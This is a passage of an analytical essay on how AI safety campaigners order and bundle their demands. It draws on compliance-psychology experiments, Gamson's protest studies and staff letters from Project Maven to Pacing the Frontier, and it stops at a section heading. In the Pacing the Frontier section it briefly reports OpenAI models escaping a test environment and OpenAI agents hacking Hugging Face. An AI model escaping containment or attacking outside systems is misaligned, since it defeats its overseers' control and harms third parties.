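*6 + (0.6 × 0.02 × 40) + (0.4 × 0.1 × 40) = 8.08.*

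The order therefore depends on which effect is stronger, and a group will rarely know that in advance. If these are the only two possibilities, pressing A first improves on B's original 10 per cent chance as long as the helpful effect is at least 29 per cent likely. This threshold is low because B's chance was already so small that it could not fall far. Small first wins are more dangerous to a demand that was already likely to succeed. If B had started at 50 per cent, and winning A would either raise that to 70 or cut it to 10, the helpful effect would have to be at least 67 per cent likely.

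Delay can also cancel the benefit. If B would remove only 20 units of risk by the time the group finished with A, pressing A first would be worth 10.4 even with the helpful effect. Delay is a serious concern for demands about pacing, which may do much less good once developers have automated AI research.

The group could open with B instead. A company that has just refused a large demand might feel obliged to grant a smaller one, or it might be too annoyed to grant anything. The table adds both possibilities, again with invented numbers, and assumes that winning B would leave A's chance at 60 per cent.

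| Order | Effect on the other demand | Expected risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| Either | None | 10 |
| A first | Winning A raises B's chance to 30% | 14.8 |
| A first | Winning A cuts B's chance to 2% | 8.08 |
| B first | Refusing B raises A's chance to 75% | 11.35 |
| B first | Refusing B cuts A's chance to 40% | 8.2 |

### Starting with a small request

Freedman and Fraser's classic paper, *Compliance without pressure* (1966), tested whether people who agree to one request become more likely to agree to another. In one experiment, a caller asked women in Palo Alto, California, a few questions about the soap they used. Three days later, the caller asked whether five or six men could spend two hours in their home, going through the cupboards and listing the products they found. About 53 per cent of the women who had answered the soap questions agreed, compared with 22 per cent of those who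 heard only the large request.

In another experiment, 76 per cent of residents agreed to have a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawn if somebody had asked them about two weeks earlier to display a tiny sign about safe driving, compared with 17 per cent otherwise. A different person made the larger request, so residents were not just doing a favour for someone they had already met. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who have agreed once may come to see themselves as the kind of person who does such things.

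Later experiments found a much smaller effect. In 1983 Arthur Beaman and colleagues reviewed the previous 15 years of research and concluded that the effect was real but weak. Nearly half of the studies had found no effect or the opposite effect.

### Starting with a large request

*Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance* (Cialdini, Vincent and colleagues, 1975) tested the opposite order. Assistants asked university students to work as unpaid counsellors to young offenders for two hours a week over at least two years, and everybody refused. The assistants then asked the same students to accompany some young offenders on a single trip to the zoo. Half agreed, compared with 17 per cent of students who were asked only about the zoo trip.

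The proposed explanation is that a person who moves from a large request to a small one appears to be making a concession, and the listener feels obliged to make one in return. A further experiment supported this. When one assistant made the large request and another made the small one, about 10 per cent of people agreed to the small request, fewer than when nobody had made the large one.

*Does social psychology persist over half a century* (Genschow, Westfal and colleagues, 2021), a direct test of the original result, repeated the experiment in another country some 45 years later and found similar rates of agreement. Across the whole literature, the effect is modest. Thomas Feeley, Ashley Anker and Ariel Aloe pooled the published experiments in 2012 and found a correlation of about 0.13 between hearing the large request first and agreeing to the small one, which is roughly the difference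 between 44 and 56 per cent of people agreeing. The correlation with doing what they had agreed to do was about 0.05, too small to distinguish from chance.

A large opening demand may help to get a safety commitment from a company without making the company any more likely to keep it.

### Why companies may respond differently

A company can take weeks to answer a demand, consulting its lawyers and working out the consequences of each answer, whereas a stranger asked for a favour on a campus or by telephone has a few seconds to decide. Several people usually share the company's decision. The manager who granted the last demand may also have left before the next one arrives, in which case any change in that manager's self-image can no longer affect the decision.

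Both techniques also have known limits that make them a poor fit for AI campaigns. Simply Psychology's *Compliance Techniques in Psychology* notes that starting small fails if people have an incentive to comply. A company that publishes a safety report because its staff threatened to resign knows why it did so, and has no reason to see itself as unusually open. Starting large fails if different people make the two requests or if the requests concern unrelated causes. In AI campaigns, one organisation often makes the severe demand and another the moderate one, so the moderate group has made no concession for the company to return.

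Companies also deal with the same campaigners repeatedly. Harvard's Program on Negotiation, in *The Door in the Face Technique*, cautions that opening with a large demand may work less well over time if the other side notices the tactic. Managers who have seen a group back down from one extreme demand will expect it to back down again.

A small first demand can still make a larger one easier to meet, for practical reasons that have little to do with psychology. Suppose a developer agrees to let outsiders test one model. It has to draft a confidentiality agreement, build a secure way for the testers to reach the model and assign staff to help them. Testing the next model will take less work because most of this setup is already done. Managers will also have learned whether the testers leak secrets or delay a launch, and if they do neither, managers may be less afraid to give them more access.

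The value of starting with a small demand depends heavily on which one the group chooses. A promise to take safety seriously, for example, creates no staff, equipment or experience that anyone could use later.

### Starting with a demand that enables others

Some demands are worth pressing early because others depend on them, even if they remove little risk themselves. Suppose demand E, for disclosure, removes only 1 unit of risk and has a 60 per cent chance of success. If E and B do not affect each other, together they remove an expected 4.6 units. If winning E would raise B's chance from 10 to 30 per cent, pressing E first raises the expected total to 9.4. Almost all of the gain from E then comes through B, so scoring each demand separately would wrongly put E near the bottom of the ranking.

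The AI company staff who asked for tools to pace AI development before asking for the pacing itself reasoned this way, and thezvi thinks it would be too late to lay the groundwork once a slowdown was needed.

Incident reporting is a strong candidate for an enabling demand. Between 70 and 91 per cent of the experts Uuk and colleagues surveyed thought it would be effective, depending on the type of risk, and many compared it to the systems that help airlines learn from near misses. If legislators and campaigners know what has gone wrong, they can make a more specific case for the next measure. The reports might also show that a danger is smaller than campaigners had claimed, which would be worth knowing even though it would weaken their case.

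Protecting whistleblowers can uncover problems that a company leaves out of its reports. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) examined whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. They concluded that a programme for AI would work better if it rewarded and protected whistleblowers, let them report anonymously, gave them advice and had enough staff and money. The programme is meant to uncover breaches of AI regulations, so it would have less to do in a country with few such regulations. It is therefore not obvious that campaigners should press for the programme before the regulations.

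Audits also depend on earlier measures. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests adding audit requirements to existing rules on transparency and whistleblowing, with the same thresholds for which companies are covered. A key difficulty it identifies is choosing standards to audit companies against, beyond existing regulations and the companies' own policies. Persuading a developer to publish a detailed safety framework would at least give an auditor something to check. But a developer that expected an audit might write vaguer promises, so there is also a case for demanding minimum standards at the same time.

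Enabling demands can be hard to win. Participants at a workshop held by Schuett and colleagues pointed out that a company's disclosures about risks could become evidence against it in a lawsuit. A company may therefore resist disclosure strongly even when the direct cost is modest. An expert surveyed by Uuk and colleagues warned that incident reports could overwhelm their recipients. A regulator without staff to read the reports would be little better placed to demand the next measure.

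### The order of issues and allies

If a company agrees to negotiate, the two sides may disagree about what to discuss first. In 1990, the economist Chaim Fershtman modelled two parties settling two issues one after the other. He found that each side would rather start with the issue that matters least to itself and most to its opponent.

Nash's rule gives a rough idea of why. Suppose a company and its staff have settled one issue on terms worth 6 units to the company and 2 to the staff, but neither side gets anything until they also agree how to divide 10 units on a second issue. The company has more to lose if the talks collapse, so Nash's rule gives the staff 7 of the 10 units and the company 3, which leaves each side with 9 overall.

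Staff negotiating about outside evaluators might therefore begin with confidentiality, which matters a great deal to the company, and leave the evaluators' powers until later. This works only if both agreements take effect at the same time, because a company that got its confidentiality rules immediately could stall on everything else. The model is of limited use to the many campaigners who have no formal talks with a company.

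The order in which a group recruits allies may matter as much as the order of its demands. In *Sequencing to Build Coalitions* (1996), James Sebenius, who studies negotiation at Harvard Business School, recommends working backwards from the person whose agreement is hardest to get and most necessary. The organiser asks whose opinion that person respects, then who could persuade those people, and so on until they reach someone who will listen now.

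The best order sometimes goes against the usual advice to secure one's own side first. In 1990 President George H. W. Bush obtained United Nations approval for using force against Iraq before he asked Congress. The Senate approved in January 1991 by only 52 votes to 47, and it might well have refused if he had asked it first. Recruiting one ally early can also drive away others the group needs more. The American government kept Israel out of the coalition because Israel's visible participation could have driven away Arab members.

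Organisers of AI campaigns face similar choices. About 4 per cent of staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the July statement on pacing, according to a count that thezvi quotes, but he believes a much larger share of the best-known people did. OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer both signed. Junior staff may feel safer signing after senior managers, and a chief executive may find it harder to dismiss a request from close advisers. The published list does not give the order of signing, so readers cannot tell from it how many people signed because senior colleagues had.

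If senior people will sign only a mild text, an organiser who recruits them first may be unable to strengthen the wording later without losing them.

### Can an early win prevent a stronger law?

The main objection to starting small is that a company may offer a modest voluntary measure to avoid a strict law. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled how this could work in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In their model, citizens can campaign for regulation but must bear the costs of organising and lobbying, so a company can head off the campaign by improving its behaviour just enough that campaigning for a law no longer seems worthwhile.

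Suppose a law would remove 40 units of risk, and campaigning for it would take effort equivalent to 25 units from its supporters. If they were sure to win, campaigning would leave them 15 units better off. Now suppose the company voluntarily adopts a measure that removes 16 units. The law would then remove only another 24, which is less than the effort of campaigning, so the supporters don't campaign and the company avoids the law.

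The supporters end up with 16 instead of 15, so they have not obviously made a mistake. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett show that, under certain conditions, such voluntary measures leave everyone better off once the cost of political campaigning is included. But AI safety measures also protect many people who would never have paid for the campaign. In this example, those people would get 16 units of protection instead of 40, and nobody would consult them about the exchange.

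The supporters also do well only if the measure lasts. If the company withdraws it two years later, they have to organise again, perhaps with less public attention.

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett tested part of their theory on releases of toxic chemicals in the United States. They found that companies reduced their releases more where membership of conservation groups was higher, and they treated higher membership as a sign of a greater threat of regulation. This supports the idea that companies act voluntarily to keep regulation away, though it does not establish that a law would otherwise have passed. It also suggests that campaigners who stop threatening a law after a small win may remove the pressure that produced it.

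Defenders of small first steps reply that a law needs people and methods to enforce it, and that voluntary measures can develop both. Schuett and colleagues describe a simple path in which companies experiment, good practices emerge, standards bodies write them down and legislators make them compulsory, though these steps often overlap. A legislator who requires outside audits before anyone knows how to audit a frontier developer may get a certificate that means very little. If several developers have already worked with auditors, the legislator can find out what access the auditors needed and which tests were useful.

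Both arguments can be right, but about different measures. If independent auditors examine a developer in a trial and publish their methods, a regulator could use the resulting expertise even if the developer later withdraws. A general pledge to develop AI responsibly produces almost nothing a regulator could use, yet it lets politicians say that the industry is dealing with the problem.

Some proposals would protect developers from legal liability if they submit to audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* cautions that broad protection in return for shallow audits by unqualified auditors would leave almost everyone worse off. Campaigners who accepted such a deal as a first step would give up the threat of lawsuits, which they might need to win a proper audit later.

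## Does a short list of demands work better than a long one?

A group that knows its most important demand still has to decide whether to make only that demand or add others. A list of five could win more concessions than a single demand, but it also gives potential supporters more to disagree with and lets a company choose which demands to answer.

### How extra demands affect support

Suppose 100 employees might sign a letter, and 80 per cent of them accept each of five possible demands. If the letter contains one demand, 80 people sign. Now suppose it contains all five, people sign only if they accept everything, and a person's view of one demand gives no clue to their view of the others. The share who sign is then

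*0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.*

In the earlier example, each signer threatens the company with an expected loss of 0.3 units, and meeting a demand costs it 20. Eighty signers threaten a loss of 24, which is enough to win one demand. Thirty-three signers threaten a loss of about 10, which is too little to win measures that cost 100.

People's opinions on different demands are rarely this independent. An employee who is worried enough to want outside evaluation probably wants better security too. Suppose 60 of the 100 accept every demand, and the other 40 have an even chance of accepting each one. Every demand still has 80 supporters on average, but about 61 people accept all five. If the same 80 people support every demand, the longer letter loses no supporters. The loss can also be larger than in the first calculation, because nobody accepts the whole list if each demand puts off a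 different 20 people.

People may also sign despite a reservation. If opinions are independent but everyone will accept one demand they dislike, about 74 people sign. Other people might sign only because the letter covers their main concern, so an extra demand could add names. Organisers therefore can't work out how many people will sign from the popularity of each demand, and have to show people the full draft.

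### What a company can do with a long list

A group with one clear demand can usually tell whether it has won. Fuller's chapter *The Outcomes of Social Movements* points out that when a group has several demands, its supporters may disagree about whether a partial win counts as success, especially if some demands matter more than others.

A company can take advantage of a long list by granting only the minor demands. Suppose staff make five demands, one worth 40 units to them and the others worth 2.5 each. The company could grant the four small ones and announce that it had accepted 80 per cent of the list, although staff would have received only 20 per cent of the value. Employees who signed mainly for one of the small demands might then lose interest in the large one.

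A company can also choose which parts of a letter to discuss. In November 2025, more than 1,000 Amazon employees published a letter to the chief executive, Andy Jassy, and other senior leaders (Paoli, 2025, *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter warning the company's AI*). They demanded a public plan to power all the company's data centres with renewable energy, a say in how their organisation uses AI, and a pledge that Amazon's AI would not be used for violence, surveillance or mass deportation.

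Amazon denied the letter's claim that it had abandoned its climate goals, citing two nuclear energy agreements and more than 600 renewable energy projects. Amazon was already doing these things, whereas the employees wanted a plan for every data centre. A spokesman responded to the letter's criticism of job cuts by referring the journalist to an executive's memo. Paoli reports no answer to the demands for a say in decisions or for a pledge on use.

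A single demand might have made it more obvious that Amazon had not agreed, but the company could still have refused or offered a weaker version. If organisers of a longer list announce in advance which demand matters most, the company gains less by answering selectively.

### Trading one demand for another

Having several demands helps in negotiation mainly because the two sides can trade them. Suppose staff want outsiders to test every model before release and want the full results published on release day. The staff value testing at 10 points, and the company loses 6 points by agreeing to it. They value publication at only 3 points, but the company loses 8 because competitors would learn from the results. The two sides could meet halfway on each issue, or the staff could give up immediate publication in return for full testing.

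| Deal | Gain to staff | Cost to company |
|---|---|---|
| Half of each demand | 6.5 | 7 |
| Full testing, no immediate publication | 10 | 6 |

Both sides do better with the trade. If the staff had asked only for testing, they would have had no second demand to give up.

Trading publication away works because the company strongly wants to avoid it and the staff care relatively little about it. If publication were worth 14 to the staff, they would get 12 by meeting halfway on both issues and only 10 by trading publication away. Employees who signed the letter mainly to secure publication may also feel betrayed by the deal. And if managers suspect that staff added a demand in order to give it up later, they will offer little in return for dropping it.

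Campaigners who never get to negotiate with a company can still make such trades with each other. Suppose three groups of 100 people have different concerns, and each person will sign only a letter that covers their own group's concern. A letter with one demand gets at most 100 signatures. Even if a quarter of each group refuses to sign because of the other groups' demands, a letter with all three demands gets 225.

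*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* shows that a broad text can attract a wide coalition. More than 40 organisations endorsed it, including the Institute for Family Studies, Progressive Democrats of America and the Center for Countering Digital Hate. A text on only one of their concerns would probably have interested fewer of them.

### Stopping a company from offsetting a concession

A company that grants one demand may cut back on other work to meet it. Suppose it agrees to test every model before release but moves engineers from its security team to do so. If the tests remove 12 units of risk and weaker security adds 8, meeting the demand has reduced risk by only 4 units. In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed a similar problem, in which employees have a reason to neglect some of their work because employers reward only the work they can measure.

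A company might fund one demand by cutting its spending on security, but a second demand can require it to maintain that spending. Campaigners don't have to list everything a company should do, but they need to consider what it is likely to cut to pay for what they ask.

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 letter from current and former AI company staff, makes four demands that reinforce each other. As TIME reported, it asks companies to stop forcing employees into agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with board members and regulators. It also asks for a culture of open criticism, and for no retaliation against people who share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. A company that granted only the first demand could still punish critics in other ways, and one that granted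 only the second could ignore the concerns it received.

The letter made four demands, but all of them were about being able to speak up. A list on one subject may lose fewer signers than one that covers unrelated subjects, because people who accept one of the demands are likely to accept the others.

### What Gamson found about protest groups

The best-known historical evidence comes from the sociologist William Gamson's *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975). Gamson studied 53 American groups, chosen at random from several hundred, that had challenged powerful opponents between 1800 and 1945. Groups with a single issue succeeded more often than groups with several, according to *The outcomes of social movements* (Giugni, 1994).

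Gamson measured success by acceptance and new advantages. A group gained acceptance if its opponents recognised it as a legitimate representative of a set of interests, and new advantages if the people it represented received benefits it had sought. *The Outcomes of Social Movements* reports that 58 per cent of the groups achieved at least one of these. According to Fuller, 49 per cent won most or all of the new advantages they sought.

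A company that meets regularly with a staff safety committee but ignores its advice has given acceptance without new advantages, which Gamson called co-optation. A company that adopts a safety measure but refuses to deal with the people who demanded it has given new advantages without acceptance, which he called preemption.

Gamson compared the groups using simple tables, and critics objected that this method could not separate the effects of different characteristics. For example, if groups with several issues were also more likely to want their opponents removed from power, they might have failed for that reason rather than because of the number of issues. Critics also thought trade unions made up too much of the sample.

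*The success of protest groups* (Steedly and Foley, 1979) reanalysed the same 53 groups using statistical methods that consider several characteristics together. Giugni reports that specific and limited goals still helped to predict success, but ranked fourth in importance. Not trying to replace the opponent ranked first, followed by having many allies and avoiding internal splits. The OpenAI staff who demanded their board's resignation in 2023 were trying to replace their opponent and did better than the top-ranked factor would suggest, though they had nearly the whole workforce on their side.

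The ranking partly supports both short and long lists. The allies a group attracts by adding demands may help it more than the broader goals hurt it. But the new allies may quarrel with the old ones. In Gamson's sample, 43 per cent of groups formally split, and these groups were less likely to succeed.

### Goldstone's challenge and later studies

Jack Goldstone published a more hostile reanalysis in 1980. He reclassified some of the groups and concluded that a group's organisation and tactics had no effect on whether it succeeded. He also modelled when groups won and found no effect on timing either. In his view, national crises mattered much more. If he was right, AI campaigners should worry less about the length of their list and more about being ready to press it when something goes wrong.

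Gamson replied the same year, in an exchange that Giugni describes as mostly about methods. In Williams, Gamson and Tilly's *Three Perspectives on Three Books* (1981), Gamson suggested that Goldstone had concentrated on technique and neglected the theory and the historical cases. He also admitted that his own method took each group out of its historical context.

Gamson was bothered by people who oversimplified his findings. He had found that groups that took an active part in violence did slightly better than average, but he rejected the conclusion that violence works. He thought groups were more likely to turn violent when they were already confident and growing in influence. His finding on single issues may need similar caution. A group might narrow its demands because it already sees a chance of winning one of them, in which case its good prospects would explain the short list.

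Later studies of the same data mostly supported Gamson's broader view that groups can influence their own success. John Mirowsky and Catherine Ross found in 1981 that a group's beliefs, goals and organisation mattered more than outside support or the situation it faced. In 1992 Scott Frey and colleagues looked only at new advantages and ran their analysis on three versions of the sample, including one with Goldstone's changes. They found that groups did better if they avoided internal splits and did not try to replace their opponents. As Giugni summarises them, neither result depends on whether a group had one issue or several.

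Measuring a group's success by its own demands can also be misleading. Amenta, Caren and colleagues (2010) argue in *The Political Consequences of Social Movements* that this measure works well for a movement with one main political goal, such as winning the vote. But a group with far-reaching goals can fail to achieve its programme and still win a great deal for the people it represents. Other researchers therefore measure the benefits a whole group of people receives, whether or not its campaigners asked for exactly those benefits.

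Whether a movement succeeded can depend on whether it is judged by its own demand or by its wider influence. The Townsend Movement, which began in 1934, wanted the American government to pay $200 a month to people aged 60 or over. The government never did, but the movement still achieved something substantial by influencing the Social Security Act of 1935, which provided financial assistance to elderly people.

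More recent evidence is mainly about clarity, and a short list can still be unclear. Academics surveyed for Apollo Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* (2023) named infighting and a lack of clear political objectives as the most important internal threats to a movement's success. But Faunalytics' *What Makes A Successful Protest Movement?* describes the evidence for a clear, consistent message as limited.

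Daniel Cress and David Snow studied 15 organisations of homeless people in American cities, and found that all the successful ones had clearly explained the problem and what should be done about it. Some of the unsuccessful organisations may have done the same, so this does not show that clarity led to success. It also does not show that a short list works better, because an organisation with five demands can still explain them clearly.

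### Five AI texts compared

AI campaigners have tried texts of several kinds since 2023. The table compares five of them, with the response from the companies concerned.

| Text | What it contains | Precision | Addressee | Signers | Company response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, 2023 | One sentence calling for a global priority | Low; no specific action | Nobody in particular | More than 350 at first | Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed |
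| Right to Warn, 2024 | Four demands on speaking up about risks | High on agreements, low on culture | Advanced AI companies | 13, six of them anonymous | OpenAI defended its record; Google DeepMind did not comment |
| Amazon staff letter, 2025 | Three demands on energy, staff influence and harmful uses | High on energy, lower on staff influence | Amazon's chief executive and senior leaders | Over 1,000, all unnamed | Amazon denied dropping its climate goals |
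| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 2026 | A broad aim of keeping humans in charge of AI | Low for the overall aim | No single addressee | More than 40 organisations, plus individuals | None known |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | One request for tools to pace automated AI development | Medium; names a task but no deadline | US government | 1,171 in July, later over 1,300 | Anthropic's chief executive and other senior staff signed |

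The Amazon letter had three demands and *Pacing the Frontier* had one, yet each had over 1,000 signers in its early days. This comparison doesn't show whether the number of demands mattered, because the texts differed in many other ways. For example, about 1.53 million Amazon employees could have signed the Amazon letter, and fewer than one in a thousand did.

The signers faced very different risks. Amazon employees published their letter the month after the company announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts, and the signers ranged from supermarket cashiers to IT support technicians. By contrast, some of the most senior people in AI backed the July statement. Nearly half the signers of the Right to Warn letter stayed anonymous, so others may have agreed with it but not dared to sign.

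The demands were also aimed at different parties. Executives can more easily sign a call for government action because it doesn't commit their own company to change anything. The Amazon and Right to Warn letters, by contrast, asked companies to restrict themselves. Timing also mattered, since the July statement appeared days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment.

A fairer test would show randomly chosen employees at one company different versions of the same letter and compare how many were willing to sign each. This would measure the effect on support, but not whether managers were more likely to agree to the demands.

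### Why a short text can still be vague

Signers of the 2023 statement organised by the Center for AI Safety said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside other large dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement was not strictly a demand, because it named no action or deadline. Executives could sign it without agreeing to do anything differently, and nobody could later show that a company had failed to comply.

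A vague statement can still be useful early in a campaign. Amenta and colleagues divide lawmaking into getting an issue onto the agenda, deciding what a law should contain, passing it and putting it into practice. Protest has the most influence at the beginning. A sentence with prominent supporters may persuade politicians to discuss a danger they had ignored. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, responded to the 2023 statement by saying that his government was looking at the issue very carefully. But somebody has to supply the details before legislators can write a law, and people who agreed on one sentence may disagree about the details.

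The request in *Pacing the Frontier* was more specific, since the signers named the kind of tools they wanted the US government to support. The government could still claim to have met it with a small research grant, because the signers did not say how much support they wanted or by when.

The comments that some signers added show how much people can disagree and still support the same request. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that developers must coordinate to slow down a "deadly race". Edward Hughes, chief scientist at Inherent, wanted time to understand how AI would change society. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped that developers would start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government. They could all support developing the tools without agreeing on when or how to use them. This probably helped the organisers collect signatures, but it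 could make it hard for the signers to agree on whether to accept a modest offer.

Making a demand more precise can reduce support as much as adding new demands. Suppose a demand has an aim, a deadline, an inspector and a penalty for breaking the promise, and 80 per cent of employees accept each one. If these opinions are independent, only about 41 per cent accept all four. This one detailed demand would therefore attract only slightly more signers than the five simple ones in the first example.

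Organisers could instead let people sign each demand separately. In that example, each of the five demands would have 80 supporters, though only 33 people wanted all of them. But if support varied, the company would see which demand was least popular and could refuse that one first.

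## What have AI company staff demanded, and what did they get?

Staff at AI companies have made public demands since at least 2018, and the outcomes of some are now known. How much the demands contributed to those outcomes is harder to tell, because staff tend to speak up when journalists and politicians are already pressing a company on the same issue, and companies rarely say who changed their minds.

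### Project Maven and Google's weapons policy

In 2017 the US Department of Defense started Project Maven, which used AI to pick out vehicles and other objects in drone footage. When Google employees found out that the company was helping build it, they wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel the project and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build technology for war. More than 3,000 had signed the letter by April 2018, and about 4,000 eventually did, roughly one in twenty of the staff at Google's parent company. About a dozen employees resigned.

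It was easy to check whether Google had cancelled the project. Cancelling also looked cheap, because Google told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million. Leaked emails later showed that it had hoped the work would grow to $250 million a year. In June 2018 the company announced that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following March. Days later, it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons or for surveillance that breached international norms. Since Google had hoped to expand this work, the protest probably caused both decisions.

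Google still granted less than the staff had asked for. Pichai said the company would keep working with the armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training. Other companies took over Project Maven after Google left, and by early 2026 the project was using a model made by Anthropic, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70*.

Google removed the promise on weapons from its principles in February 2025. Two senior executives justified the change by saying that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security. The principles were voluntary, so Google could change them without anyone's permission. Google probably also had more to lose by keeping the promise than before, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were by then offering their models for national security work.

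Protesting inside Google had also become riskier. In April 2024 the company fired about 50 workers after sit-ins over a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government.

### The Right to Warn letter

The 13 people who signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in June 2024 asked for the freedom to speak about risks rather than for any particular safeguard. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. People who had signed confidentiality agreements could make these demands without revealing what they had seen. But the letter offered so few details that readers could not judge how serious the dangers were, and Platformer criticised the signers for this.

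OpenAI conceded part of the first demand before the letter appeared, so the letter cannot have caused that change. The company had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, which put nearly $2 million at risk (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down in May 2024 after journalists reported on the agreements, and Kokotajlo signed the letter in June.

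The letter had more influence on lawmakers, or at least on the people who lobby them. Two years later, Sayidali and colleagues cited its complaint about gaps in whistleblower protection to argue for a federal law. California passed its own whistleblower law in 2025, which covers some of what the signers wanted. Other people had also lobbied for such laws, so it is unclear how much the letter contributed.

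### "We Will Not Be Divided"

During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI staff signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged their employers to refuse domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, as Anthropic had, TechRadar reported. The staff feared that the Pentagon would get each company to give in by convincing it that the others were about to.

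The letter showed each company's managers that staff elsewhere wanted the same limits. But the signers did not threaten to leave, and they asked their employers to support a competitor while its customer, the Pentagon, was looking for a new supplier. The Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contract and later agreed to one with OpenAI.

People disagree about whether OpenAI kept to the limits its staff had asked for. The Center for AI Safety describes the contract as allowing autonomous kill chains, systems that find and attack targets without a person deciding each time. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the deal, he said it prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. A few days later, after heavy criticism, he said OpenAI would add wording to rule out deliberate surveillance of Americans. OpenAI published only extracts of the contract,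 so outsiders cannot check either description against the full text.

The added wording is the closest thing to a result from the staff's demands. Staff may have contributed to it, but customers and commentators were also criticising the deal then, and OpenAI could hardly have ignored them.

Groups representing staff at Amazon, Google and Microsoft published a statement against the Pentagon's demands on 27 February. Amazon Employees for Climate Justice and several unions also asked Congress for a law to stop the government from buying surveillance data from data brokers, which collect and sell personal information. Such a law would limit what the government could feed into an AI system, whichever company supplied the system.

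### Pacing the Frontier

*Pacing the Frontier*, the staff statement of July 2026, makes only one request. It asks the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of "automated AI development", in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. The signers wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to this, and that capabilities might then advance too quickly for anyone to understand or control the results.

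The staff argued that industry, governments and society may need the option to buy time, and that the world currently has no way to do so. They did not ask anyone to slow down, and they did not say what the tools for buying time would be.

The signers' decision to address the US government follows from their explanation of the problem. They wrote that every company and every country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Addressing one employer would therefore have meant asking it to fall behind, and addressing all American companies would have left out China. The US government could regulate American companies and negotiate with other countries. Christian Ryan, a foreign national who works at Anthropic, commented that he saw American support for the effort as existential.

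The statement came out on 28 July and had 1,171 signers by the next day. Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI researcher who signed, later put the total at 1,386 in a post quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. About 84 per cent of that total had therefore signed within roughly a day, which suggests that the organisers had privately collected most of the names beforehand. The alarming events of August and September can have added only a couple of hundred signers.

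Wang guessed that the signers made up 8 to 10 per cent of all staff at frontier developers. In an earlier count, the share at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google was about 4 per cent. The two figures are probably based on different definitions of staff. According to Korbak and colleagues, OpenAI was well represented, with 394 signers.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and at least four of his co-founders signed. The chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines also signed, as did Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a group that campaigns on AI companies' conduct, told Fortune (2026) that it was striking to see so many staff from different companies agree.

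OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the idea, as Allwork.Space's *More than 1100 tech workers urge U.S. to back global effort* (2026) reported. OpenAI said AI development may accelerate so much "at some point in the future" that the world will need to pace it. Anthropic said its research, published the month before, pointed to the need for such tools. Neither endorsement committed the company to do anything.

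### Did the July statement make later steps possible?

Six weeks after the statement came out, many of the industry's leaders were discussing the pace of AI development. Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon supported him, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Altman told an employee meeting that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become normal until widely recognised safety standards existed.

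On a generous reading, the staff made it easier for executives to support a slower pace publicly. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wrote that he signed because the statement would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. An executive who privately favours a slower pace has good reason to keep quiet if rivals might treat the remark as weakness. After 28 July, that executive could see that senior people at four or five competitors had signed the same statement. The staff also supplied a mild word, "pacing", for an alarming idea. Korbak and colleagues credit Wang with coining the word in this sense, and chief executives were soon using it.

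The less flattering reading is that the companies endorsed a request that left the work to the US government and did not require any developer to delay a model or spend money. The request was also not new for Anthropic, which had called on the major developers in June to consider a coordinated pause, according to Allwork.Space.

Other events could also explain the September endorsements. At the end of August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its findings on how OpenAI's agents had hacked the company Hugging Face. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic set off the September debate, described that report as a "holy s—" moment, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Amodei's essay came out four days after Coxon resigned. The staff statement probably influenced executives' wording and made them more confident of support,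 but it probably had little effect on the timing of the endorsements.

The US government had not granted the request by December. The closest proposal in Congress was a new draft of the FRONTIER Act, a bill on the most powerful AI systems. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the draft would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. This would help officials see how fast automated research was moving, but it would not give them a way to slow it.

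People have also described the request as larger than it was. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* called it a letter calling for a slowdown in October, and Wang herself wrote that it asked the government to pace AI development. This may help campaigners, who can now cite more than a thousand staff in favour of slowing down. But some of the signers agreed only to having the option to slow down, and could fairly object to being cited this way.

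### The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff

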